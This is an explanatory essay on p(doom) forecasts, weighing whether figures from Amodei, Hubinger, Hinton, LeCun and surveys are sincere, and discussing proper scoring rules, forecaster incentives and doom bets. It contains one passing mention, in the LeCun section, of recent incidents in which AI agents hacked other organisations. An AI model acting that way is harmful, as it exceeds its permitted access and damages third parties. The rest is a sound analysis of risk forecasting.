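# Do Experts Who Warn of AI Catastrophe Mean It, and How Much Should Their Forecasts Count?

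## What does it mean for a forecast of AI risk to be sincere?

On 17 September 2025, an interviewer at a conference in Washington asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, for his p(doom), an informal name for a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Amodei said he hated the term, but gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI and a 75% chance of things going "really, really well". He had used the same 25% before, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025).

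According to L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, the term seems to go back to a Boston programmer in 2009, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky later spread it. It was mostly AI researchers who traded such numbers until September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), publicly agreed with him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described two common readings of Hubinger's post: a communications blunder, or "fear marketing" from a company about to sell shares. The first reading assumes that he believed what he wrote and the second usually assumes that he didn't, though a company can also advertise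 a fear its staff really have.

Amodei had complained about this sort of suspicion in June 2025, in an interview that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) discussed. He said that everyone assumes optimists and doomers are exaggerating, and nobody asks "what if they're right?" Whether he exaggerates and whether he is right are separate questions that need different evidence. To find out whether Amodei believes his 25%, one could check whether he gives colleagues the same figure in private, whether he changes it for different audiences, and what he does with his money and time. His repeating the number is only slight evidence, because he could just as easily repeat a figure he had merely memorised. Checking whether the 25% is right means studying AI systems and the methods for controlling them, rather than his state of mind. The outcome won't settle whether the forecast was right, because a 25%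 forecast allows for both outcomes.

A forecast of AI risk is *sincere* if the stated probability matches the speaker's *credence*, which is the probability they actually assign to the claim. A forecaster is *calibrated* if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about one in five of the events to which they assign a 20% probability happens. Calibration is a property of a long run of forecasts, so a single forecast can't be calibrated or miscalibrated. A forecast's *weight* is how much it should change the credence of someone who hears it.

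A forecast can be sincere and wrong. A doctor might tell each of a hundred patients that she is 90% sure of her diagnosis, and mean it every time, but be right about only sixty of them. An insincere forecast can also be right. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) retells a story about Louis XI of France, who had resolved to execute his court astrologer and first asked him to predict his own death. The astrologer answered that he would die three days before the king. He said this to save his life, so the forecast would have been insincere even if it had come true. A forecast can also be sincere and well calibrated but still uninformative. In a town where it rains on three days out of ten, a man who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning will be well calibrated, but his forecasts won't help residents decide which days to take an umbrella.

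Critics of the AI warnings differ on whether the warnings are sincere, though their complaints can sound alike. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and a winner of the 2018 Turing Award, called Amodei "completely deluded" in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. LeCun was accusing him of sincere error, since a deluded man believes what he says. In the same interview, LeCun said that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", which is closer to a charge of insincerity. The two charges are hard to reconcile where they apply to the same people.

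The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that some of these warnings are sincere but denies that they deserve weight. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he finds good reason to think that people at some of the companies hold these fears, but less reason to think that they understand how the world works outside their technical field. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly argue, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, that forecasters don't intend to mislead, but that their numbers are misleading because no validated model or method produced them. The philosopher Carissa Véliz does question sincerity in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), but only for some speakers and with the qualifier "at least in part".

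### Scoring an honest report

Forecasting tournaments can make honest reporting the best strategy for anyone who cares about their result. They can do this with a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their true credence. The best known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. A forecaster who gives an event probability *q* receives a penalty of (1 − *q*)² if it happens and *q*² if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

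Suppose the forecaster's credence is *p*. Before the outcome is known, she expects a penalty of

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

This equals (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). She can't change the second term, which depends only on her uncertainty about the event. The first term is the added penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when *q* = *p*.

If a forecaster with a credence of 10% is penalized by the square of her error, her expected penalty for reporting it honestly is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. Inflating it to 30% raises the expected penalty to 0.1 × 0.49 + 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.13, and reporting zero raises it to 0.10.

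The squaring matters because without it, a forecaster can lower her expected penalty by misreporting her credence. Suppose the penalty were the distance between the report and the outcome, which is 1 − *q* if the event happens and *q* if it doesn't. With the same 10% credence, her expected penalty would be 0.18 if she reported honestly and only 0.10 if she reported zero.

Even a proper scoring rule gives forecasters only a limited incentive to report what they believe. Under the Brier score, a small distortion adds little to the expected penalty (reporting 15% instead of a believed 10% adds 0.0025). The incentive also works only on forecasters who care more about their score than about other benefits of reporting a different number, such as gaining attention or avoiding controversy.

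Nobody scores forecasts made in interviews, so Amodei faced no penalty for saying 25% on that stage and would have faced none for saying 5% or 60%. Plenty of people tell the truth even when lying carries no penalty, so this isn't evidence that he made the number up. But a listener who wants to know whether he meant it needs a reason to believe him other than the scoring that encourages sincerity in a tournament.

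Amodei's forecast can't be scored, because scoring needs a single number, a date and an event that an outsider could recognise, and he gave only the number. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* (2025) took "badly" to cover threats to societal systems, existential risks, misuse and runaway outcomes, which could include disasters that most people would survive. His 25% for a very bad outcome and 75% for a very good one also add up to 100%, which leaves no chance of a middling one. He was probably speaking loosely, and if so, the 25% may be loose too.

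### What the published figures refer to

Hubinger was more exact. On 9 September 2026, he wrote on X about the chance of AI killing all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quoted the post. He specified an event and a deadline but only a minimum probability, so his actual estimate could be 11% or 60%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* pointed out that he was speaking for himself and not for Anthropic. He later called the risk from today's models low, and his estimate is about systems that nobody has built yet.

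Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on machine learning, has given more than one figure. In December 2024 he put the risk of AI causing human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20%, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). On the day of Hubinger's post, a presenter on the BBC's *Newsnight* asked him whether the chance within a decade was above 10%. He replied that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" but that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he called it "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%. In Vienna that autumn he placed himself between people who say zero and people who say 99%. News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton* presents the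 10 to 20% as a way of marking a serious possibility, with no statistics behind it.

This makes the definition of a sincere forecast somewhat harder to apply. Hinton evidently believes that the risk is serious and well above 1%, but he may have no exact credence for the 10% to match. Axios made the same point about AI laboratories generally, where 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. A fairer test for such a speaker is whether the number falls within the range he would defend.

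LeCun, on the other side, gave Forlini no probability. He isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The headline's "zero concerns" refers, in the article, to recent incidents in which AI agents hacked other organisations. The technology commentator Prakash Narayanan, debating Shapira in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, called the chance of doom by 2050 "literally zero". But he also gave a 5% chance that silicon will have replaced every human body by then, which many people would count as doom.

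Surveys and tournaments put a fixed question to many people, although the wording can change the answers considerably. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament with two groups of participants. Domain experts had professional knowledge of the risks, while superforecasters were generalists with a record of high accuracy on questions that mostly settle within a couple of years. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, including nuclear war and pandemics, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For AI alone, the superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 10%, with a quarter of respondents at 1% or lower and a quarter at 25% or higher. Harford also mentions the Automatic AI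 Risks Outlook, a new automated forecasting project that involves the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

| Who | Date | Figure | Event | Horizon | How obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Sept 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | Answer on stage, in Axios |
| Evan Hubinger | Sept 2026 | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | His own post, in CBS News |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Dec 2024 | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | Thirty years | Public estimate, in La Nouvelle Tribune |
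| Geoffrey Hinton | Sept 2026 | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Reply to an interviewer who supplied the number, in NDTV Profit |
| Yann LeCun | Oct 2026 | No number; not worried "at all" | AI wipes out humanity | None | Interview with Forlini |
| Experts; superforecasters | 2022 | Medians 6%; 1% | Human extinction from any cause | 2100 | Tournament, in Forecasting Research Institute |
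| Superforecasters | 2022 | Medians 2.1%; 0.38% | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity; AI causes extinction | 2100 | Same tournament, in The Irish Times |
| Nine expert forecasters | 2023 | 30.5% | AI catastrophe kills most of humanity | 2200 | Group forecast, in The Irish Times |
| AI researchers | Dec 2024 | Median 10% | Extinction or extreme disempowerment | Not given | Survey, in Hanania |
| Automatic AI Risks Outlook | 2026 | Below 0.5%; below 5% | AI kills about a billion people | 2030; 2050 | Automated forecasts, in Harford |

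In only two cases does the table show different people or groups giving a figure for the same event over the same period. The experts and the superforecasters answered the same question about extinction from any cause, and Hinton was responding to Hubinger's number. The other figures are for different events, different periods, or both, so Amodei isn't necessarily more than twice as worried as Hubinger just because his figure is more than twice as high. The choice of event alone can make a large difference. In the same tournament and with the same deadline, the superforecasters gave a 2.1% chance of a catastrophe and a 0.38% chance of extinction.

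A forecast's time horizon matters as much. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20% over thirty years, at a constant yearly risk, implies roughly 3.5 to 7% for a single decade, so the 10% he accepted for the next decade is higher. He may have grown more worried since 2024, or he may expect most of the danger to come early. His remarks in Vienna suggest that he may also not be doing this arithmetic at all.

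Some forecasts also depend on a condition. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who developed the method of training chatbots on human feedback and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15%. In November, La Nouvelle Tribune reported, he spoke of something like a coin flip, or about 50%, if the laboratories build as fast as they can. The two figures can be consistent, because only the second assumes an all-out race. If they cover the same three years and he hasn't changed his mind, they imply that he thinks such a race is at most about 30% likely.

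The numbers also change when people repeat them. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but gave no probability. Hubinger's 10% was for "within the next decade", meaning ten years. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger correctly but a few lines later says he gave a greater than 10% chance by 2030. The Irish Times also combines Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline, and L'Express attributes the 10% to Coxon. If the yearly risk is constant, 10% over ten years implies only about 4% by the end of 2030, so the combined version more than doubles Hubinger's estimate.

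Some of these forecasts conflict however their terms are defined, so at least one is badly off even if every forecaster is sincere. If AI kills all humans by 2036, it will have killed at least a billion by 2050. Anyone who accepts Hubinger's figure for the first event must therefore give the second at least 10%, but the Automatic AI Risks Outlook puts it below 5%. The superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100 is even further from Hubinger's figure, though they answered before the release of ChatGPT.

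We can usually test a forecast by waiting to see what happens. Tetlock dealt with vague pundits by tying each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline, but Harford remarks that for the death of all humans this is "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic". If extinction happens, nobody will be left to mark the forecast correct. If humanity survives to 2036, a forecast of 10% takes a Brier penalty of 0.01 and a forecast of 0.1% takes practically none. Any scores that people are alive to read will therefore favour the sceptics, even if 10% was the right probability.

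It takes a long time to find out whether these forecasts are right. Many participants in the 2022 tournament will be dead by 2100, and Amodei set no date. Few forecasters have money at stake. Hubinger's post doesn't commit him to pay anyone if the decade passes safely. LeCun would owe nothing if he were wrong, and the catastrophe would leave no one to collect a debt from him.

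## What reasons do experts have to state a number they do not hold?

Hubinger and LeCun won't win or lose money when their forecasts come due, but each can gain or lose from what he says now. Stating a high number can bring some of these gains. Alarm attracts attention, and Axios reported that Coxon's resignation post drew over 110 million views within days. Organisations that study AI risk can raise money more easily if the risk looks large. A company may profit if fear leads to rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow, or if customers take a product's danger as a sign of its power.

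Other incentives favour a low number. A researcher who talks about extinction may face ridicule from colleagues or pressure from an employer. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies use to train their models, and he could lose sales if governments acted on Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20%. In September 2026 Huang said that the estimate rested on neither science nor research, according to a Chinese article, DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*. This incentive doesn't show that he was insincere, any more than Amodei's position at Anthropic shows that Amodei was.

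A single interest can also push in both directions. When Hubinger wrote his post, Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. Investors who learned from him that AI is extraordinarily powerful might pay more for the shares. But he also wrote that the company has no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under human control, which might lead investors to pay less.

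### The charge that the warnings are marketing

In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, the writer Cory Doctorow (2026) calls worrying about intelligent AI "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy". He doesn't think that AI is intelligent or that current techniques will make it so. He fears that a salesman will persuade employers to replace their workers with software that can't do the work. Talk of extinction would help such a salesman, because a system that might overpower humanity sounds as if it could easily do a clerk's job.

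In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to a company's own benefit, for example by supporting safety rules that only a large firm can afford to meet.

The charge that these warnings are advertising is hardest to answer when it doesn't accuse anyone of lying. A company that benefits from fear can hire people who are sincerely afraid and let them speak freely, while its competitors ask their worried employees to keep quiet. Hubinger's warnings could then be sincere and still work as advertising. The public would hear honest opinions from a sample that commercial interests had helped to select.

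One reply is that the warnings began before the motive existed. Axios pointed out that influential figures in AI had expressed views like Hubinger's for years. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, collects several examples. In 2023 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became a whistleblower against OpenAI, said that AI doom was 70% likely. That same year Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, put his figure above 80%, up from about 20% two years before. A share sale in 2026 can't explain these numbers, although the head of a non-profit also has to raise money.

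According to Fortune, Hinton answers the regulatory charge by saying that the big companies lobby for less regulation. This is only a partial answer, because a company that opposes most regulation can still support a rule that hurts its rivals.

Coxon wrote that the warnings are "not a marketing stunt" and that executives choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). If he is right, the estimates they give in public are lower than the ones they hold. But this is one former employee's account of conversations that nobody else can check, and he had just left in protest.

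The content of the warnings is better evidence against the marketing theory. A company selling a powerful product would also want buyers to think it is under control, and Hubinger told them it might not be. Axios compared this to Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe and that Boeing doesn't know how to fix it. The warnings also encourage politicians to restrict the product. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, which would cost Anthropic far more than a week of publicity could earn it.

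The marketing theory therefore explains a chief executive's vague figure better than it explains Hubinger's post, and it hardly explains what academics say. Even Doctorow treats Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, as a sincere opponent. After they debated in Montreal in April 2026, Doctorow described Bengio as very smart and "very certain" that AI is about to become superhuman. Where the theory does hold, it gives listeners a reason to ignore a warning but not to think that AI is safe, since a company with something to sell might issue the same warning whether or not it was true.

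### Why scientists may say too little

Experts can also have reasons to understate a risk. James Hansen (2007) argued in *Scientific Reticence and Sea Level Rise* that his fellow climate scientists were playing down the danger from melting ice sheets because scientists are rewarded for caution, and because a researcher who raises a false alarm suffers more than one who stays quiet about a real danger. In *Climate Change Prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes, O'Reilly and colleagues (2013) compared past predictions with what later happened and found that scientists had more often underestimated than exaggerated several effects of warming, a tendency they called "erring on the side of least drama".

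There are signs of similar restraint among AI researchers. Hinton left Google in 2023 and said this let him talk freely about the risks, which suggests he had felt less free before. That year Bengio said he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns but worried that simply declaring "We're doomed" wouldn't help, according to Fortune (2023). Those who did speak out met resistance. In a reply reported in University of Toronto's *Risks of artificial intelligence must be considered as the technology evolves*, Hinton said a *Nature* editorial had dismissed talk of existential risk as fear-mongering that distracts from the actual risks.

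Hinton also considers what an audience will tolerate. He told *The Guardian* in October 2026 that anyone who starts talking about moral obligations to AI systems will lose their listeners, DoNews reported. He was discussing the treatment of AI, not the chance of extinction, but a speaker who avoids one subject to keep his audience might also lower the estimate he states for the same reason.

The comparison with climate science is limited. Brysse and her colleagues could use later measurements to show that scientists had been too cautious, but nobody can check extinction forecasts that way. What counts as restraint also depends on a researcher's colleagues. Among people who work on AI safety full-time, someone who says 1% may have to justify that number more than someone who says 20%.

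### Copying the consensus, or leaving it

Economists have studied these pressures among people who forecast economic growth for a living. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2004), in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, describe a forecaster with two sources of information: what everybody knows, and a private signal such as the output of her own model. If the public expectation is *μ*, with precision *ν* (the inverse of its variance, so a higher number means more reliable), and her signal is *s*, with precision *τ*, her honest forecast is

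(*τs* + *νμ*) / (*τ* + *ν*)

Suppose the public expects growth of 2%, her model points to 6%, and the two are equally reliable. Her honest forecast is 4%.

Now suppose that she cares only about seeming well informed, and that her clients believe she is honest. If she says 4%, they will infer that her model gave 6%, and at the end of the year they will compare that 6% with actual growth. She expects growth to be 4%, so she expects her model to look two points too high. She would seem better informed if they thought it had given 4%. An honest forecaster whose model gave 4% would announce 3%, so she announces 3%.

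Leaning towards the consensus stops working once clients understand the trick. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that in equilibrium, when clients correctly anticipate how forecasters behave, forecasts become vaguer instead. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2012) explains that a forecaster can then credibly tell clients whether growth will be above or below what the public expects, but not by how much.

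A forecaster who wants attention has the opposite incentive. In a contest where everyone who predicts growth correctly shares a prize, she is most likely to be right if she says 4%, but she would then share the prize with many competitors, who also give weight to the public's 2%. If she moves a little further from 2%, she barely lowers her chance of winning and shares the prize with fewer people. In the equilibrium that Marinovic and colleagues derive for a pure contest, she would give her own model a weight of about 0.62 instead of 0.5 and announce roughly 4.5%.

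Forecasters who hold identical beliefs can still publish different forecasts. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, assume that employers pay forecasters partly for accuracy and partly for the publicity that comes from being right. Suppose that only publicity counts, and that a hundred forecasters all believe growth has a 70% chance of being 2%, a 20% chance of being 3% and a 10% chance of being zero. If they all say 2%, each has a 70% chance of getting a hundredth of the publicity, or 0.7% on average. Anyone who switches to zero has a 10% chance of getting all of it, which is worth about fourteen times as much. Forecasters will keep switching until 70 say 2%, 20 say 3% and 10 say zero.

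Laster and colleagues tested the model on 1,197 forecasts of American economic growth that 129 firms had supplied to a newsletter between 1976 and 1995. Forecasters at banks and industrial corporations, whom the economists expected to care most about accuracy, stayed closest to the consensus. Independent forecasters, who have the most to gain from being noticed, strayed furthest, which made them less accurate. Of the 38 firms with long records, only one beat the consensus over the whole period.

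Marinovic and colleagues used 1,318 forecasts in *Business Week* between 1972 and 2004 to estimate how much the forecasters exaggerated. The forecasters gave their private information a weight of about 0.27, while honest forecasters would have given it about 0.13.

This doesn't prove that the forecasters were exaggerating on purpose. Marinovic and colleagues accept that people who sincerely overrate their own information would produce the same pattern. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* reports that people who aren't professional forecasters also revise their predictions too much when news arrives. They have little publicity to gain from this, so some of the professionals' exaggeration is probably honest error too.

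These models apply only loosely to AI, because both the contest and the reputation depend on an outcome that people will see. Marinovic and colleagues note that if clients could never observe the outcome, a forecaster who cared only about her reputation would always repeat the public expectation. Forecasts of extinction by 2100 come close to that case. But AI forecasters have no single public expectation to repeat, since the safe number may be 20% in an AI safety group and close to zero in an economics department. The great uncertainty about the subject should also make them less inclined to repeat any consensus. In a laboratory experiment, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, found that people who wanted to appear well informed reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain.

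A growth forecaster also has to be right before *Business Week* prints her photograph, while Coxon got 110 million views long before anyone could know whether he was right. Getting attention before a forecast can be checked gives someone who wants publicity more reason to exaggerate than the economists' contests do.

These incentives push forecasts towards the consensus, or away from it in the direction of the forecaster's own information, so neither favours high numbers over low ones. The accusation of marketing applies only if the speaker benefits when the audience believes one particular thing. Stock analysts are sometimes in that position, since their employers want business from the companies they assess. Marinovic and colleagues cite evidence that analysts with a history of optimism had more successful careers than equally accurate peers.

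### Paying people for correct answers

Political scientists have measured insincere answers more directly. In American surveys, Democrats and Republicans disagree about plain facts, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber, Hill and colleagues (2015) tested how much of this disagreement was belief and how much was cheering for one's own side. In a 2008 survey, they gave a randomly chosen group a better chance of winning a gift card for each correct answer. The gap between the parties was about 55% smaller in this group than among people without the incentive.

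In a second experiment they paid small sums for each correct answer, and the gap fell by about 60%. When they also paid a smaller amount for answering "don't know", the gap fell by about 80%. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot Be Serious*, ran similar experiments on nationally representative samples, asking about the state of the economy. Paying for accuracy removed roughly half of the difference between the answers of supporters and opponents of the president's party.

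So people do sometimes state, in large numbers and for no reward, things that they don't believe or have never thought about. Opinions about AI are starting to divide people into camps, and giving a p(doom) can be a way to show which camp one belongs to. But the surveys don't show that offering Hubinger and LeCun a dollar would halve the gap between them. The survey respondents were members of the public, and most had little reason to think about the questions, whereas experts on AI have often thought about their answers for years and defended them under their own names. The researchers could also pay respondents for correct answers because they could look those answers up, which nobody can do for a forecast of extinction.

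The payments for "don't know" may be the most relevant to AI. Many respondents had given a definite answer when they were unsure, and they admitted it once they were paid to. An interviewer who asks for a p(doom) rewards the guest who gives a number, and Hinton has repeatedly given one while insisting that nobody knows how to estimate the probability.

### Hinton's two figures

In a recorded conversation in 2024, Hinton said he actually thought the existential threat was "more than 50%", but added, "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less." He gave 10 to 20% as the plausible figure after taking into account "the opinions of everybody I know".

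This may only be deference, though it looks at first like a confession of insincerity. Someone whose well-informed colleagues disagree with her has good reason to move towards their view, because she may be the one who is mistaken. On this reading, Hinton's arguments alone would lead him to a figure above 50%, and 10 to 20% is his credence after allowing for the possibility that they are wrong. The size of the adjustment isn't absurd. If his colleagues averaged 5%, he would arrive at 15% by giving his own 50% a little over a fifth of the weight.

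He would be insincere if he privately believed the higher figure, planned his life around it, and gave the public the lower one to seem moderate. His words "I don't say that" fit this reading, but "the opinions of everybody I know" suggests that he lowers his figure out of deference to other people's views. Deference seems more likely, since someone hiding his real estimate wouldn't normally give it on camera and explain why he usually leaves it out.

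His later explanations are different again. In June 2025, on The Diary Of CEO's *Godfather of AI* (2025), he said LeCun's confidence and Yudkowsky's certainty of disaster were both extreme. Asked which of them he would bet on, he said he didn't know and the probability lay somewhere in between. He described the 10 to 20% as "just gut", based on the idea that people are still building these systems and are "pretty ingenious". He didn't mention deferring to colleagues. On another occasion he gave a 20% chance of catastrophic outcomes within twenty years, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*.

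In October 2026 he answered Huang's criticism by saying that he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted people to understand that something extremely serious could really happen, DoNews reported. He compared the risk to a car with a 10% chance of rolling over, which he said nobody would get into. If he wasn't predicting anything, his figure is closer to a warning than to a forecast.

A listener who relies on Hinton alone should probably use his 10 to 20% figure, because it already takes other people's views into account. But someone averaging many experts' opinions should use his figure above 50%, because otherwise the sceptics count twice, once in their own answers and again in Hinton's. Marinovic and colleagues describe a similar problem in economics, where an average of honest forecasts still gives too much weight to the information that all the forecasters share.

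### What AI researchers answer in surveys

Researchers who answer an anonymous survey get neither publicity nor ridicule for a frightening number. AI Impacts, a research group, has run several such surveys. For the 2023 edition, it emailed people who had published at six leading venues for AI research, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, took part (Grace et al., 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Different respondents received different versions of the question about extinction.

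| What the question asked about | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

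The medians in the table also contradict each other. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together, yet its median is twice as high. Naming a specific danger probably made it easier to imagine. If a few words can double the median, many of these researchers can't have had a firm credence before the survey.

A larger change of wording gives a very different impression. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) describes a University College London survey that asked researchers an open question about their concerns. They mostly wrote about issues like misinformation and job losses. The article argues that a question about extinction steers people towards extreme answers. That is a fair complaint about how prominent extinction looks among researchers' concerns, but the answers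 to the two questions don't conflict. A homeowner may think there is a 5% chance of a serious fire over the years and still name the mortgage when asked what worries her.

Low participation is a bigger weakness. People who think about AI risk may be more willing to answer questions about it. In the most extreme case, where everyone who ignored the email would have said less than 5%, only about 8% of those invited would put the risk at 5% or more. That is very unlikely, but the survey can't rule it out. AI Impacts has since published its code, which lets outsiders check the calculations but doesn't show what the people who never replied think. There are also few similar surveys to compare it with. AlexChalk (2025) asked other forum users for some in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and already knew of two, both from 2022 and one by Grace herself.

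Anonymity doesn't guarantee candour either. Marinovic and colleagues expected economic forecasters to exaggerate less in an anonymous survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, but the forecasts there were even more spread out than the signed ones. People in the industry told them that forecasters often submit the same number they have prepared for the public. An AI researcher who has been saying 10% at conferences may likewise give 10% in an anonymous survey.

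Even so, the surveys are evidence against the idea that experts invent high numbers for the public. Hubinger's "more than 10%" and Hinton's 10 to 20% are above the 2023 median, but a large minority of researchers gave similar figures when nobody was going to quote them. Kokotajlo's 70% and Hendrycks' 80% are much further from the median. Both men may still have been sincere, because journalists and authors look for people with striking opinions, and the figures they print would be more extreme than the survey's even if every expert were sincere. They also look for people at the other extreme, such as LeCun.

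## Can someone who expects catastrophe bet on it, and does declining to bet show disbelief?

A bet can encourage honesty between two people who disagree about the future, as the payments did in the surveys, because each expects to lose money by overstating a belief. But suppose Hubinger bet LeCun $1,000 that AI will kill all humans by 2036. If Hubinger lost, he would have to pay, and if he won, both men would be dead and he couldn't collect, whatever the odds. He could only lose money by betting, even if he believed his forecast, so we could infer nothing about his beliefs from a refusal.

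### Paying the pessimist first

The usual solution is for the optimist to pay first. The pessimist can spend the money before the predicted catastrophe, and repays a larger sum if the world survives to an agreed date. Yudkowsky described a version of this with yearly payments in 2007. In 2017 he made such a bet with Bryan Caplan, an economist who had never lost a public bet. As Caplan recounts in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth" on that date.

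This is a loan that the borrower keeps if the world ends. Because the $200 rises with inflation, doubling the money in 13 years means a real (after-inflation) interest rate of about 5.5% a year (2^(1/13) ≈ 1.055). Caplan calls it primarily a bet that real rates will stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could double his money without Yudkowsky's help. He would also have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause, because he couldn't collect in any of those cases.

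What the bet shows about Yudkowsky's credence depends on what else he could do to get or use $100. Suppose he is risk-neutral, which means that he cares only about the average result, and that $100 to spend today is worth as much to him as a certain $100 × (1 + *r*)^13 in 2030. If he gives the end of the world a probability *p*, he expects to repay $200 × (1 − *p*) on average. The bet is then worth taking if

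*p* ≥ 1 − (1 + *r*)^13 / 2

If his alternative is a savings account that pays 1% after inflation, $100 today grows to about $114 by 2030, and he should accept only if his credence is at least 43%. A small change in the rate changes this minimum a lot.

| Real rate at which he trades money now for money later | Lowest credence at which he should accept |
|---|---|
| 1% | 43% |
| 3% | 27% |
| 5% | 6% |
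| 5.5% or more | None |

Someone who would otherwise borrow at 5.5% or more, perhaps on a credit card, should take Caplan's money even if he is sure the world will survive. So an outsider can't tell from the bet alone whether Yudkowsky's credence was 43% or zero.

The 43% figure also depends on Yudkowsky spending the money. If he put the $100 in the savings account to repay Caplan, he would have $114 in 2030 and owe $200. He would lose $86 if the world survived and gain nothing if it ended. A cautious pessimist therefore has little to gain from such a bet. Some critics conclude that these bets make no sense for anyone who intends to pay, but a borrower can spend the money now and repay it from later earnings.

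The risk of default weakens the evidence further. If Yudkowsky saw a one-in-five chance that he would never repay Caplan even if the world survived, the 43% would fall to 29%. The stakes are also so small that other motives could easily outweigh them. Yudkowsky asked Caplan to announce that he strongly preferred the world to survive and was trying to exploit Caplan's winning record to help it do so. This was presumably half a joke, but it suggests that the $100 wasn't his reason for betting.

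We can learn just as little about Caplan's beliefs from his side of the bet. He calls Yudkowsky's fear "fanciful", but if he could otherwise have earned 5% a year on shares, the bet was worth taking as long as he thought it at least 94% likely that the world would survive and Yudkowsky would pay. If his alternative was the 1% savings account, 57% was enough.

Bets like this can only attract people who assign extinction a very high probability. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10%, the minimum that Hubinger gave, and discounts future money at the same 1% rate. She should promise to repay no more than $123 for each $100 she receives, which is a real interest rate of about 2.1%. A sceptic who lent to her on those terms would earn about one percentage point a year more than from his savings account, with no security if she defaulted. She has no reason to accept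 Caplan's terms, and he has hardly any reason to offer her better ones.

### Colbourn's two bets

Greg Colbourn, an investor who campaigns for a halt to AI development, has made larger bets. He had said that AI as capable as people was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of leading to doom. In one bet, Vasco Grilo, a donor who had moved his giving from AI safety to animal welfare, sent €10,000 in 2024 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organisation of his choice.

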